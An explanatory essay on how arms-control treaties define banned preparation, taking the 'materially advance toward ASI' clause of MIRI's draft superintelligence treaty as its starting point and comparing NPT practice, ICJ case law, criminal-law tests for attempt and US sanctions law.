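# Treaty clauses against "materially advancing toward" a dangerous technology: how arms control defines preparatory conduct

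## What a ban on preparation is, and why treaties include one

Arms control treaties forbid states to acquire or use particular weapons. Some also forbid work that leads toward the weapon, and these must define which work counts, because much ordinary science and industry leads toward weapons in some degree. The same problem arises in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. The book argues against building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Article I of the draft treaty bars states from developing or deploying ASI, and also forbids them to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI".

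The same sentence gives the reason, which is "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". If nobody can tell how much more progress would produce ASI, a rule that bans only ASI itself may not apply until ASI already exists. MIRI's revised version of the text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps the clause almost word for word and adds another reason, that a developer might create ASI by accident. It contrasts this with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people but does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one unintentionally.

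That protocol bans only a prohibited outcome, the finished thing or act a treaty is meant to prevent. The ASI clause also covers preparatory conduct, meaning activity that comes before the outcome and makes it easier or quicker to reach. The clause's wording has no great authority, since no state has negotiated it and the 2025 text describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law". But the difficulty they ran into is real and much older than AI.

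Uranium enrichment shows why a treaty might ban preparation as well as the weapon itself. Natural uranium contains only a little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises the share. Most power reactors need a modest increase and a bomb needs a large one, but a plant that can enrich uranium for a reactor can, with time and some rearrangement, enrich it for a bomb. Treaty drafters must decide whether to forbid enrichment by a state that has no bomb and says it wants electricity.

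### The argument for stopping early

The case for banning preparation has three premises: a ban on the outcome alone applies too late, states reach the outcome through earlier steps, and other states can identify and stop some of those steps. If all three hold, states that are serious about preventing the outcome should ban some of the earlier steps in their treaty.

Late warning was already a concern in 1946, when a board of consultants under David Lilienthal advised a US State Department committee, chaired by Dean Acheson, on how to control atomic energy. The resulting *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called it "unrealistic" to rely on a simple agreement to outlaw the use of atomic weapons in war. Its second section lists criteria for an adequate plan, including that danger signals must "flash early enough" for other nations to act, alone or together. If a treaty banned only the finished bomb,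 the enriching state would breach nothing until it had one, and its neighbours would then be dealing with a nuclear power rather than a suspicious factory.

The premise is different for ASI. Governments know what a nuclear weapon is but lack time to respond. Scher and colleagues think that in AI nobody knows where the line is, because the field cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. They add that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new systems, and controls on use are more invasive. This is a stronger claim than the nuclear one, and it depends on more assumptions. Someone who expects a misbehaving AI system to be containable will see less need to stop well short of it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view that AI developers are not on track to make such systems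 safe.

The premise about earlier steps is hardly controversial for nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium or plutonium. Anyone who wants one has to go through a small number of industrial processes. The route to ASI is less certain. Scher and colleagues attribute current progress to larger training runs and better algorithms, but they concede that a different approach to AI might need far less computing power, and that their agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded. A clause that named only the known steps would miss an unknown route. The need to cover unknown routes is probably the best defence of open-ended wording such as "materially advance toward", but it also makes that wording vague.

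Whether outsiders can detect preparatory steps depends on the technology of the day. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were "huge and bulky in the extreme" and used enormous amounts of power, which made such a plant hard to hide. The board expected this to last but warned that it was "not a law of nature". Large AI training runs are also hard to hide at present, because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but they become easier to hide as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continues, a step that now takes a data centre would eventually take only a household computer, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into algorithms as well as large training runs.

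The three premises support a ban only on steps that matter and can be detected. They do not address the burdens a ban would impose, and the objections start with those burdens.

### The argument against

Enrichment, reactors and the training of nuclear engineers are dual-use, meaning they serve both permitted and prohibited ends. A clause that banned everything that brings a state nearer to a bomb would also ban a large part of civil nuclear power.

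States that wanted nuclear power would not have accepted such a clause, and the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 does not contain one. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as the state respects the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. Article III requires that even inspections avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development. The enriching state can cite both articles.

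Lilienthal's board, though alarmed, also rejected a total ban. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that outlawing atomic energy "in all of its forms" and sending out an army of inspectors would exhaust the ban's enforcers and "provide no security". In the letter that accompanied the official edition, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee praised the plan for putting only the activities that were dangerous to security under international control and leaving other research as free as possible. MIRI's drafters share this reluctance to ban too much. Their preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" before arguing that this case is an exception.

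A qualifying word such as "materially" can narrow a clause that is too wide, but each state can interpret it to suit itself. A state that enriches uranium can say that its plant does not materially advance it toward a bomb, while its neighbour says that it does. Scrupulous governments may give up harmless work to be safe, while others use the vague wording to avoid giving up anything. The draft ASI treaty would let states act against violators, with force as a last resort, so a loose definition of a violation would also give a hostile government a pretext to act.

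The full phrase is "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Treaty", and later articles describe a good deal of conduct. If the phrase covers only what those articles describe, it adds no obligation of its own. If it covers more, states can use the general law of treaties to work out how much more.

### Who owes what, and how anyone checks

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT)* (1969) sets out the basic rules. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever title they give it. A party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. After signing a treaty, a state often still has to ratify it, which means giving its final consent. Between signing and ratifying, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Parties must perform their obligations in good faith, while a state that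 never joins has no obligations under the treaty.

However it is drafted, a ban on preparation therefore binds only states that join the treaty and remain in it. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons without breaching it. The NPT also allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the enriching state could build up its plant while complying with the treaty and then leave. To close this gap, MIRI's draft agreement would require parties to deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that stay out. Formally, that duty falls on the parties, who have consented to it.

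An obligation is what a party must do or refrain from doing, and verification is how the other parties find out whether it has complied. The NPT puts the two in separate articles. Article II commits a state without nuclear weapons not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires the state to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection of nuclear material and facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that commitment.

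A state can break its safeguards obligations without making a weapon or meaning to. If the enriching state declares its plant, reports its uranium and admits inspectors, it is complying with Article III, and the inspectors' presence does not make enrichment suspect. If it also runs a second plant in secret, it has broken those obligations, even if all of its uranium really is for the reactor. Much of what people loosely call a ban on preparation is a rule of this kind, which permits a step but forbids the state to take it unobserved.

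### How states read a disputed clause

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and annexes. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that establishes such agreement. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning applies.

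Under Article 32, the negotiating record is a secondary source. An interpreter may use the treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances of its conclusion to confirm a reading, but may use them to determine the meaning only where interpretation under Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

These rules also apply to states that are not parties to the Convention, such as the United States, which signed it but has not ratified it. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice repeated that Articles 31 to 33 reflect customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. The Court also described the elements of Article 31 as "a single combined operation", so a government cannot rely on a term's dictionary meaning and ignore the other elements.

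A tribunal might have to decide whether the enriching state has violated a treaty that forbids activities that "materially advance toward" a nuclear weapon. In the ordinary sense of those words, a working enrichment plant does bring its owner more than trivially closer to a bomb. If the treaty also guarantees peaceful nuclear energy, as the NPT does, that context weighs against a reading that would outlaw reactor fuel. The treaty's purpose of preventing nuclear weapons supports a broader ban. If the parties have openly accepted reactor-fuel plants for twenty years, in a way that shows they agree such plants are lawful, that practice may well be decisive. If the record shows that delegates considered a ban on enrichment and voted it down, the state's lawyers will certainly cite it.

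So a vague clause does bind states, although its meaning is settled late, through argument and practice. States can settle it sooner through the treaty's governing body. The Court noted in the same opinion that such a body's decisions can count as later agreements on interpretation, insofar as they express agreement in substance between the parties. A conference of the parties could therefore define "materially" for enrichment, but it would need the enriching state's agreement, which may be hard to get once the plant is running.

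Interpreters of the ASI clause would have less guidance, because it has no practice or negotiating record. MIRI's commentary explains what the drafters intended, but the drafters are not states, so interpreters would probably give it little weight unless governments had relied on it in negotiations.

### Five tests

Treaty-makers have mostly tried not to leave the question to interpreters. They have used five tests to define the preparatory conduct they want to stop, and each gives a different result for the enriching state.

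| Test | What the ban covers | What it means for the enriching state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Work done for the prohibited end | It may enrich for the reactor but not for a bomb |
| Stage | Work beyond a set point, such as the move from research to development | It may study enrichment in a laboratory but not build the plant |
| Inherent danger | Work so hazardous that no purpose excuses it | It may not enrich at all, even for the reactor |
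| Number | Work beyond a measured limit | It may enrich up to a fixed level and no further |
| List | Items or activities that the treaty names | It may not acquire the named equipment |

Real treaties mix these tests. The NPT's protection of "peaceful purposes" is a purpose test. Its rule on exports comes closer to a list. A party may supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover the material, so someone has to decide which equipment fits that description. The AI draft relies heavily on numerical limits, measuring the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP). MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the limits as a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. A developer could stay below both limits and still have to judge whether its work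 "materially" advanced toward ASI.

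## "Preparation", "attempt" and "materially" in law

### When preparation becomes a breach

In general international law, a state that prepares to break an obligation has not yet broken it. The leading authority is a dispute over a joint system of dams and locks that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, and Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute, known as Variant C, that it could build alone. Czechoslovakia started building a dam on its own territory in November 1991. In late October 1992 it closed the riverbed and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water into the canal that fed the Gabčíkovo power plant.

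In its 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty by diverting the river, but not by building the works that made the diversion possible. Czechoslovakia had built on its own territory and could have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached agreement, so construction did not "predetermine the final decision to be taken". The Court treated the distinction between a wrongful act and the preparation that often precedes it as an ordinary one, also familiar in domestic law. The judges divided nine to six on this point.

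Because of this distinction, Hungary could not terminate the treaty over the preparatory works. It had complained since July 1991 that the works were contrary to the treaty. In May 1992, five months before the diversion, it gave notice of termination, citing Czechoslovakia's refusal to suspend the works as the immediate cause. The Court found the notice premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty.

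The standard was lenient. Czechoslovakia had rejected even a temporary halt to construction and kept building through months of talks. The Court seems to have asked whether Czechoslovakia could still turn back, rather than whether it was likely to. Under that approach, a state that enriches uranium for a reactor faces little legal risk, since it can always stop at reactor grade.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies general international law, adopted the Court's reasoning in the commentary to its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The Commission wrote that whether preparation amounts to a breach depends on the facts and the content of the obligation, and that no formula can settle it in advance. States can expressly prohibit an attempt, as they did in the Genocide Convention, which makes the attempt itself wrongful. The Commission found no international equivalent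 of "anticipatory breach", the rule in some systems of contract law that lets one party respond as soon as the other has definitively refused to perform. The closest rule is a provision of the Vienna Convention that lets parties respond to a state that repudiates a treaty outright.

On this account, the three duties in *Article I* of MIRI's draft treaty apply at different moments. A party must not "seek to develop" ASI, which resembles a ban on attempts and depends on what the state is trying to do. It must also prevent ASI development within its borders. Under the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, which may be too late in the case of ASI. Only the third duty, the ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI", covers preparation regardless of its aim, and how much preparation it covers depends largely on the meaning of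 "materially".

### How criminal law separates preparation from attempt

Criminal courts have drawn this line for much longer than international ones. Most legal systems punish an attempt to commit a crime but not mere preparation for one, and judges have developed several tests for telling the two apart.

American lawyers often use the "substantial step" test for attempt from the Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute published in 1962. The defendant must have taken a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. Lying in wait for a victim or possessing materials specially designed for the crime can qualify. The test depends mainly on what the defendant has already done.

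Under the older "dangerous proximity" test, a court looks at what remains to be done. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men drove around New York looking for a payroll messenger they planned to rob, and the police arrested them before they found him. Their intent was not in doubt, but New York's highest court set aside Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had not found the messenger and so were not yet close to robbing him.

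The New Zealand judge John Salmond favoured an "unequivocal act" test, under which the conduct itself must show the criminal purpose. On his view, a man who buys matches meaning to burn a haystack has not attempted arson, because people buy matches for many reasons. He has attempted it if he goes to the haystack, lights a match and blows it out when he sees someone watching.

Article 25(3)(f) of the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes a person liable for attempting a crime by action that "commences its execution by means of a substantial step", if the crime fails to occur for reasons independent of the person's intentions. The states that wrote the statute took "commences its execution" from continental European law and "substantial step" from American law. A person who completely and voluntarily gives up the criminal purpose is not punishable for the attempt.

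All of these tests assume a defendant whose purpose the prosecution can prove. This assumption is hard to apply to a state, because ministers, generals and engineers may want different things and the documents that would show the state's purpose are secret. The general law of state responsibility also does not require proof of intent unless the particular obligation does. The substantial-step test is the most weakened by these differences, because it measures a step partly by how well the step confirms a plan. Without the plan, a court has to decide whether the step was big enough, which is the same difficulty that "materially" raises.

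The dangerous proximity test carries over best from criminal law to treaties, because outsiders can estimate how much work separates a state from a weapon without knowing what its leaders intend. Governments already make such estimates about nuclear programmes. But the test applies only once a state is close to a weapon, and a treaty that bans preparation is meant to allow action earlier.

The unequivocal-act test also works without a confession, but dual-use steps are equivocal by definition. An enrichment plant running at reactor grade looks civilian, so the test would cover only the last and most obviously military work. The Rome Statute's exemption for people who voluntarily abandon an attempted crime also fits states badly. A person who gives up a planned murder is no longer a threat, but a state that halts a weapons programme still has the plant and trained staff to resume it.

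Under *Article II* of MIRI's draft treaty, the parties must presume that any AI development which exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is aimed at creating ASI. An accuser therefore does not have to prove what a government intended, but the presumption also treats a careless developer like one that is trying to create ASI. It does not apply to work within the limits.

### Resolution 1540 and attempts by private actors

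International weapons law does cover attempts, but mostly those by private people or groups. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), adopted under the part of the UN Charter that lets the Council bind all states, forbids states to support non-state actors that "attempt to develop, acquire, manufacture" or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from engaging in such activities, attempting them, or helping or financing them.

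The Council did not define an attempt, so each state applies the test in its own criminal law, and conduct that is an attempt in one country may be mere preparation in another. The US biological weapons statute punishes attempts, threats and conspiracies as well as completed offences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons*. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority, so these provisions do not cover a government's own weapons laboratory.

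A legislature that thinks the law of attempt applies too late can make preparation a separate offence. Doyle (2023), in *Terrorist Material Support*, describes a US statute that punishes anyone who provides material support knowing or intending that others will use it "in preparation for" certain terrorist crimes. The statute applies even if no attack is near, but the prosecution must still prove what the supporter knew or intended.

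### "Materially" in US sanctions law

The existing phrase closest to "materially advance" is in American sanctions law. Since 1991, Congress and successive presidents have authorised penalties against foreigners who contribute "materially" to weapons programmes, though the conditions have varied.

Congress began with the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991. Its provision on suppliers, *Sanctions against certain foreign persons*, applies to a foreign person who has "knowingly and materially contributed", through exports or certain other transactions, to the efforts of specified countries or groups to acquire or use such weapons. In 1994 Congress took a similar approach to nuclear exports in *Sanctions for Nuclear Proliferation*, which applies to exporters who contributed "materially and with requisite knowledge". *Prohibition on assisting nuclear proliferation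 through provision of financing* sets a stricter condition for bankers and other financiers, whose contribution must be knowing, material and direct. Each of these laws requires knowledge as well as a material contribution, so a supplier deceived by a buyer can avoid sanctions even if the goods were important.

President George W. Bush left that protection out of Executive Order 13382, *Blocking Property of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferators and Their Supporters* (2005). The order allows the State Department to freeze the US assets of foreign persons if it determines that they engaged, or attempted to engage, in activities that "have materially contributed to, or pose a risk of materially contributing to" the spread of weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. A risk of a material contribution is therefore enough. The order defines "person" and "entity" but not "materially".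 It also dispenses with advance notice, on the ground that a warned target could move money at once.

Congress had been more cautious when the target was a government. Under another part of the 1991 act, *Control and Elimination of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, substantial preparation is grounds for an inquiry, but only use leads to sanctions. When persuasive information indicates a substantial possibility that a foreign government "has made substantial preparation to use or has used" such weapons, the president has sixty days to determine whether the government has used them.

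Officials have applied the 2005 order to research as well as shipments. In July 2024 the State Department sanctioned an Iranian company, Hakiman Shargh, over chemical weapons research and development (*U.S. Sanctions Target Iran's Chemical Weapons Research*, 2024). In May 2025 it sanctioned three Iranians and one entity with ties to SPND, a defence research organisation it considers the direct successor to Iran's pre-2004 nuclear weapons programme. The department's announcement refers to dual-use research "applicable to nuclear weapons" (*U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications*, 2025). One of the three men headed a group that works on explosives, according to the accompanying fact sheet (*Imposition of New U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research*, 2025).

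The department's announcement contains no estimate of how much closer this research had brought Iran to a bomb. In the summary of its *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions* (2025), the department wrote only that the targets satisfied "one or more applicable legal criteria". The department said its aim was to "delay and degrade" SPND's ability to do nuclear weapons research.

The government may not need to find a material contribution to block a supplier. Once it has blocked an organisation under the order, it can also block anyone who provides that organisation with goods or services, however minor. In September 2026 the Treasury used the order against ten individuals and companies that had procured weapons or parts for Iran's defence ministry, which the State Department had designated in 2007. One had procured electronics, including connectors, for a ministry aircraft maker, according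 to *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). The Trump administration wanted such economic pressure to bring Iran to peace talks, according to Shalal's *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (2026).

An undefined word can work in sanctions because one government interprets it and freezes only property within its reach. Under a treaty, the accused state would have as much right to interpret the word as its accuser. The sanctions record is useful to treaty drafters mainly because it shows that at least one government thinks research alone can be a material contribution, though it does not show how much research is enough.

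The law of treaties uses "material" in another sense. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach is material if the state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. "Material" there refers to the importance of the provision, so even a small violation of an essential provision can qualify. That sense probably doesn't fit "materially advance", which concerns how far an activity takes a state toward the technology.

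### Three readings of "materially advance"

In ordinary English, "materially advancing toward" could mean three things. It may mean that a step made a real causal contribution because the programme made substantial use of it, which is the natural sense of "materially contributed" in the sanctions laws. It may mean that the step makes the outcome arrive earlier than it otherwise would, which is the concern of an official who wants to "delay" a programme. Or it may mean that little distance remains once the state has taken the step, as in the dangerous-proximity test. These readings often agree, but they can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

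Suppose a programme needs 36 months of work to reach a prohibited outcome, and a treaty counts a step as material if it saves at least three months. At the start, a laboratory finds a shortcut that removes six months of work. If it had not, a rival would have found the same shortcut a month later, and the programme would have used it.

If "materially" refers to causal contribution, the laboratory has breached the treaty, because its shortcut saved six months. If it refers to earlier arrival, the laboratory has not breached the treaty, because it brought the programme's completion forward by at most one month, which is below the threshold. With the shortcut, the programme finishes in month 30. Without the laboratory, it would spend a month on the old route and then adopt the rival's discovery, finishing in month 31 if that first month's work was wasted and in month 30 if none of it was.

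If "materially" refers to remaining distance, the treaty needs a different kind of threshold, say twelve months from completion. Thirty months remain after the shortcut, so the step is lawful. If the programme had been fifteen months from completion, the same six-month saving would have left nine months and put the laboratory in breach.

Now suppose that nobody finds a shortcut and the programme proceeds in 36 steps of one month each. No single step advances it by three months, so under the first two readings the state reaches the prohibited outcome without ever taking a material step. Similar problems have occurred in arms control. Under the third reading, the first 24 steps are lawful, but the 25th is not, because it leaves only eleven months of work.

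| What "materially" measures | Line in the invented treaty | Six-month shortcut at the outset | 36 steps of one month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Three months of work saved or done | Banned: six months | None banned |
| Earlier arrival | Three months sooner | Allowed: one month at most | None banned |
| Remaining distance | Under twelve months left | Allowed: 30 months left | Steps 25 to 36 banned |

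Drafters would have to fix a defect in each reading. The causal contribution reading ignores what would have happened anyway, so it may penalise a state for a step that made almost no difference to when the technology arrived. The earlier arrival reading lets every competitor argue that somebody else would have taken the same step. Two laboratories in a close race could each point to the other, and neither would be in breach even though together they had brought the technology forward by six months.

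That excuse largely fails if the rival is also bound by the treaty, because the fair comparison is then with a world in which both comply. Neither would find the shortcut in that world, so the laboratory's step counts as the full six months. Only a rival outside the treaty should reduce the figure to one month. A drafter who prefers this reading should specify that the comparison assumes all parties comply.

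Judging whether a step is material by the distance that remains after it works only if somebody knows how long the path is. That is roughly true for nuclear weapons but not for ASI, which is why MIRI's draft treaty includes the ASI clause. An interpreter who followed the treaty's purpose would therefore have trouble adopting this reading. The reading also works badly close to the line, where even a trivial step would count as material because little distance remains, unless the treaty also required a minimum contribution.

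The treaty could solve the problem of the 36 steps by counting contributions cumulatively, so that the third one-month step would reach the three-month line. Lowering the line would not solve it, because a state could divide its work more finely. The International Law Commission's articles already provide for such obligations. Where a rule defines a series of acts as wrongful in aggregate, the breach occurs with the act that completes the series and then extends back to the first.

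That provision does not turn a series of individually lawful acts into a breach, so it would apply only if states drafted the obligation in aggregate terms. The ASI clause refers to "activities" in the plural, which gives an accuser an argument for adding them up, though not a strong one. A clearer clause would specify the date from which activities are counted and whose work is included. Otherwise a state could reset the count by moving the programme to another laboratory.

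## Judging by purpose: "manufacture" in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to manufacture them, but it does not define "manufacture". Governments therefore have to work out how early in the development of a weapon the ban applies, as they do with "materially advance". Since 1968, the usual answer has been that it depends on the purpose of the work.

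### The text of Articles II and IV

*Iran, Nuclear Weapons, and International Law*, from the American Society of International Law, quotes Article II in full. Under it, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, not to receive them or control over them from anyone, and not to seek or receive any assistance in manufacturing them. Each promise also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid the ban by saying that its device is for civilian work such as digging canals.

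Article II's ban on seeking assistance applies earliest. A state that asks a foreign supplier to help it make a bomb breaches the ban by asking, even if the supplier refuses. Whether work that a state does alone breaches the article depends almost entirely on what "manufacture" means.

In 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty "void of any loopholes" that might let states spread nuclear weapons, according to CSSS/JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019). The negotiators left a large loophole, because no article says where manufacture begins. The Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy applies only "in conformity with articles I and II", so it ends at that same unspecified point. The treaty also does not identify the evidence that would show a state was trying to manufacture a weapon, as the Carnegie Endowment has pointed out.

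Some of this vagueness was deliberate. *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* (Jonas and Braunstein, 2018) says that the negotiators knew about enrichment and about reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, but chose not to mention either in Article IV. An express right to both would have entitled every party to the technologies that produce bomb material, and the nuclear powers were unwilling to grant that. The vaguer wording let each side present the text at home as a victory.

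"Peaceful purposes" has no agreed definition either. Jonas and Braunstein note that the United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive rather than non-military. The difference matters for submarine reactors, many of which run on highly enriched uranium. Their purpose is military, but Article II does not ban them because they are not explosive devices. The test of purpose under the NPT must therefore be whether the work is for a nuclear explosive, and a state may have a lawful naval use even for uranium that would be suitable for a bomb.

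### The Foster criteria

The closest thing to an official definition of "manufacture" came from William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation. In 1968, he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which was considering the treaty, that facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) records his two examples, which were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components "which could only have relevance" to such a device. Foster also said that other activities might breach Article II and that the United States thought a comprehensive definition impossible.

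Foster also described to the senators activities that the United States would not treat as breaches in themselves. A state could enrich uranium and stockpile fissionable material for a peaceful programme, as long as the work was under safeguards. It could also develop plutonium-fuelled reactors under safeguards, and study the properties of plutonium metal as part of that work. Safeguards would not prove that an activity complied with the treaty, but they would help to allay suspicion. James Acton reproduced this less well-known part of the testimony in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), taking it from the standard history of the negotiations, Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2010).

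Foster's examples of prohibited work are easier to apply than his general rule. A prototype bomb, or a part with no other use, is itself evidence of purpose, so an inspector who finds one does not need to know what the government intended. In this respect the examples resemble Salmond's unequivocal-act test in criminal law. Earlier work, such as enrichment, is much weaker evidence, so applying the general rule to it requires other evidence of purpose, which a government can usually hide.

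The criteria are not part of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, what one government told its own legislature is supplementary evidence at best. Even so, according to the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom Acton cites, nobody has challenged the criteria. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped to negotiate the text, wrote that historians of the negotiations generally accept them as authoritative. Weiss, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, reports their view but doubts whether all the present parties would agree.

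Acton and Weiss differ over the role of safeguards. Acton takes Foster to mean that Article IV permits almost anything short of building a bomb, provided the work is under safeguards and the intent is peaceful. He adds that intent is impossible to determine in practice. Weiss thinks safeguards are irrelevant to Article II. On that view, a secret plant that really makes reactor fuel breaches Article III but not Article II. Weiss is probably right logically, but if Acton is right that nobody can establish intent, governments will look at safeguards anyway because they can check a safeguards record.

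### The narrow and wide readings

On the narrow reading, a state manufactures a nuclear weapon only when it physically builds the device or its parts. Joyner defends this reading in *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law* and accuses Western governments and the IAEA of misinterpreting the treaty in Iran's case. The ordinary meaning of the word supports him, since people do not usually say that a firm has manufactured a car when it has only designed one. The treaty's wording also supports him, because Article IV refers to the right to "develop" nuclear energy, while Article II does not mention developing weapons. According to Weiss, a paper that Japan submitted to the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1975 similarly argued that the NPT does not explicitly prohibit weapons research that stops short of producing a device.

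*Misinterpreting the NPT*, a review in Arms Control Today of Joyner's 2011 book on the treaty, criticized the book as close to an advocate's brief and selective with its facts. A more specific difficulty is that Foster's rule refers to the purpose of "a particular activity" and does not limit that activity to building.

On the wide reading, a programme aimed at a weapon breaches Article II even if the state has not yet made any part of one. The State Department took this view in its 2005 report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements. It concluded that Iran was "pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons" and had sought and received help to do so, both in violation of Article II. The department based this conclusion on the programme's breadth, secrecy, covert purchasing and poor economic rationale, and on Iran's repeated failure to report to the IAEA.

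Ford (2010), in *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*, gives the fullest defence of this method. Christopher Ford, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, concedes that assessing a programme's intent is a "judgment call", because inspectors are unlikely to find a memorandum ordering a bomb. His answer is that a government should publish the signs it looks for, so that others can judge its conclusions. The 2005 report had listed five:

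- undeclared nuclear facilities
- purchasing that does not fit a civil programme, for example through front companies or false documents
- more security than a civil plant needs
- a pattern of safeguards violations that suggests deception rather than incompetence
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a good deal of sense for weapons

Four of the five signs mainly concern secrecy, and states can have other reasons to be secretive. A government that expects sanctions may buy through front companies, and one that expects air strikes may bury its plants. The sign about a programme's logic bears more directly on its purpose, but it depends on an economic judgement, and many states have built civil nuclear plants that never made money.

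Eldon Greenberg, a lawyer whom Jonas and Braunstein quote, would deal with the missing evidence with a presumption. Other states should presume that an activity is for a weapon if it carries a great risk of proliferation, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be reliably safeguarded. MIRI's draft treaty uses a similar presumption for AI development above its limits. Greenberg's is harder to invoke, because the accuser must first show that all three conditions hold.

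American practice shows how unstable the results can be even when the treaty stays the same. The 2010 edition of the compliance report cut the discussion of Article II from 639 words to 162, by Ford's count, and dropped the list of signs. It still treated purpose as relevant but did not find Iran in current violation. Ford believes the Obama administration removed the standards to let Iran off. There was also new evidence. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate had judged that Iran's military worked on nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003 and then stopped. The 2010 report called the issues behind the 2005 finding "unresolved", and in 2016 the department decided they had been resolved.

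### Designs, dual-use parts and undecided governments

If a state's physicists design a bomb on paper, they have manufactured nothing on the narrow reading, but on the wide reading the answer depends on their purpose, which may not be clear from the drawings. Weiss recalls that an American weapons laboratory once asked newly hired physicists to design a bomb from published literature, to find out whether outsiders could do the same and so measure the danger of proliferation. A state without nuclear weapons could give the same explanation, and Weiss doubts that Foster's criteria would rule it out.

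The answer changes if the design comes from abroad, because the drafters said during the negotiations that receiving "information on design" would count as receiving assistance in manufacture. A state that buys a blueprint has therefore breached Article II, even though a state that produces an identical blueprint itself may not have. This is an odd result for a treaty concerned with weapons, although a transfer does involve a second party who might disclose it.

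A component with a civilian use falls outside Foster's example, because he spoke of components that could only be relevant to a bomb. Iran, for example, developed a type of fast-acting detonator. In 2015 the IAEA judged that the detonators had characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive, but acknowledged that civilian industry and conventional armed forces were increasingly using such detonators. On the narrow reading, making them is lawful at least until someone makes them for a particular device. On the wide reading, whether they are lawful depends on whether they are for a mining programme or a bomb programme, so an accuser has to prove what the rest of the programme was for.

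The hardest case is a government that wants to be able to build a bomb but has not decided to build one. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, distinguish three conditions that people often confuse:

| Condition | What the state has | What it intends |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Advanced nuclear capabilities that came from peaceful or other military work | No plan for a weapons option |
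| Hedging | Capabilities that it has developed so that it could build a weapon | To keep the option and hold back for now |
| Threshold status | The means to acquire a device within roughly three to six months of a decision | To keep a short route open, with a plan for using it |

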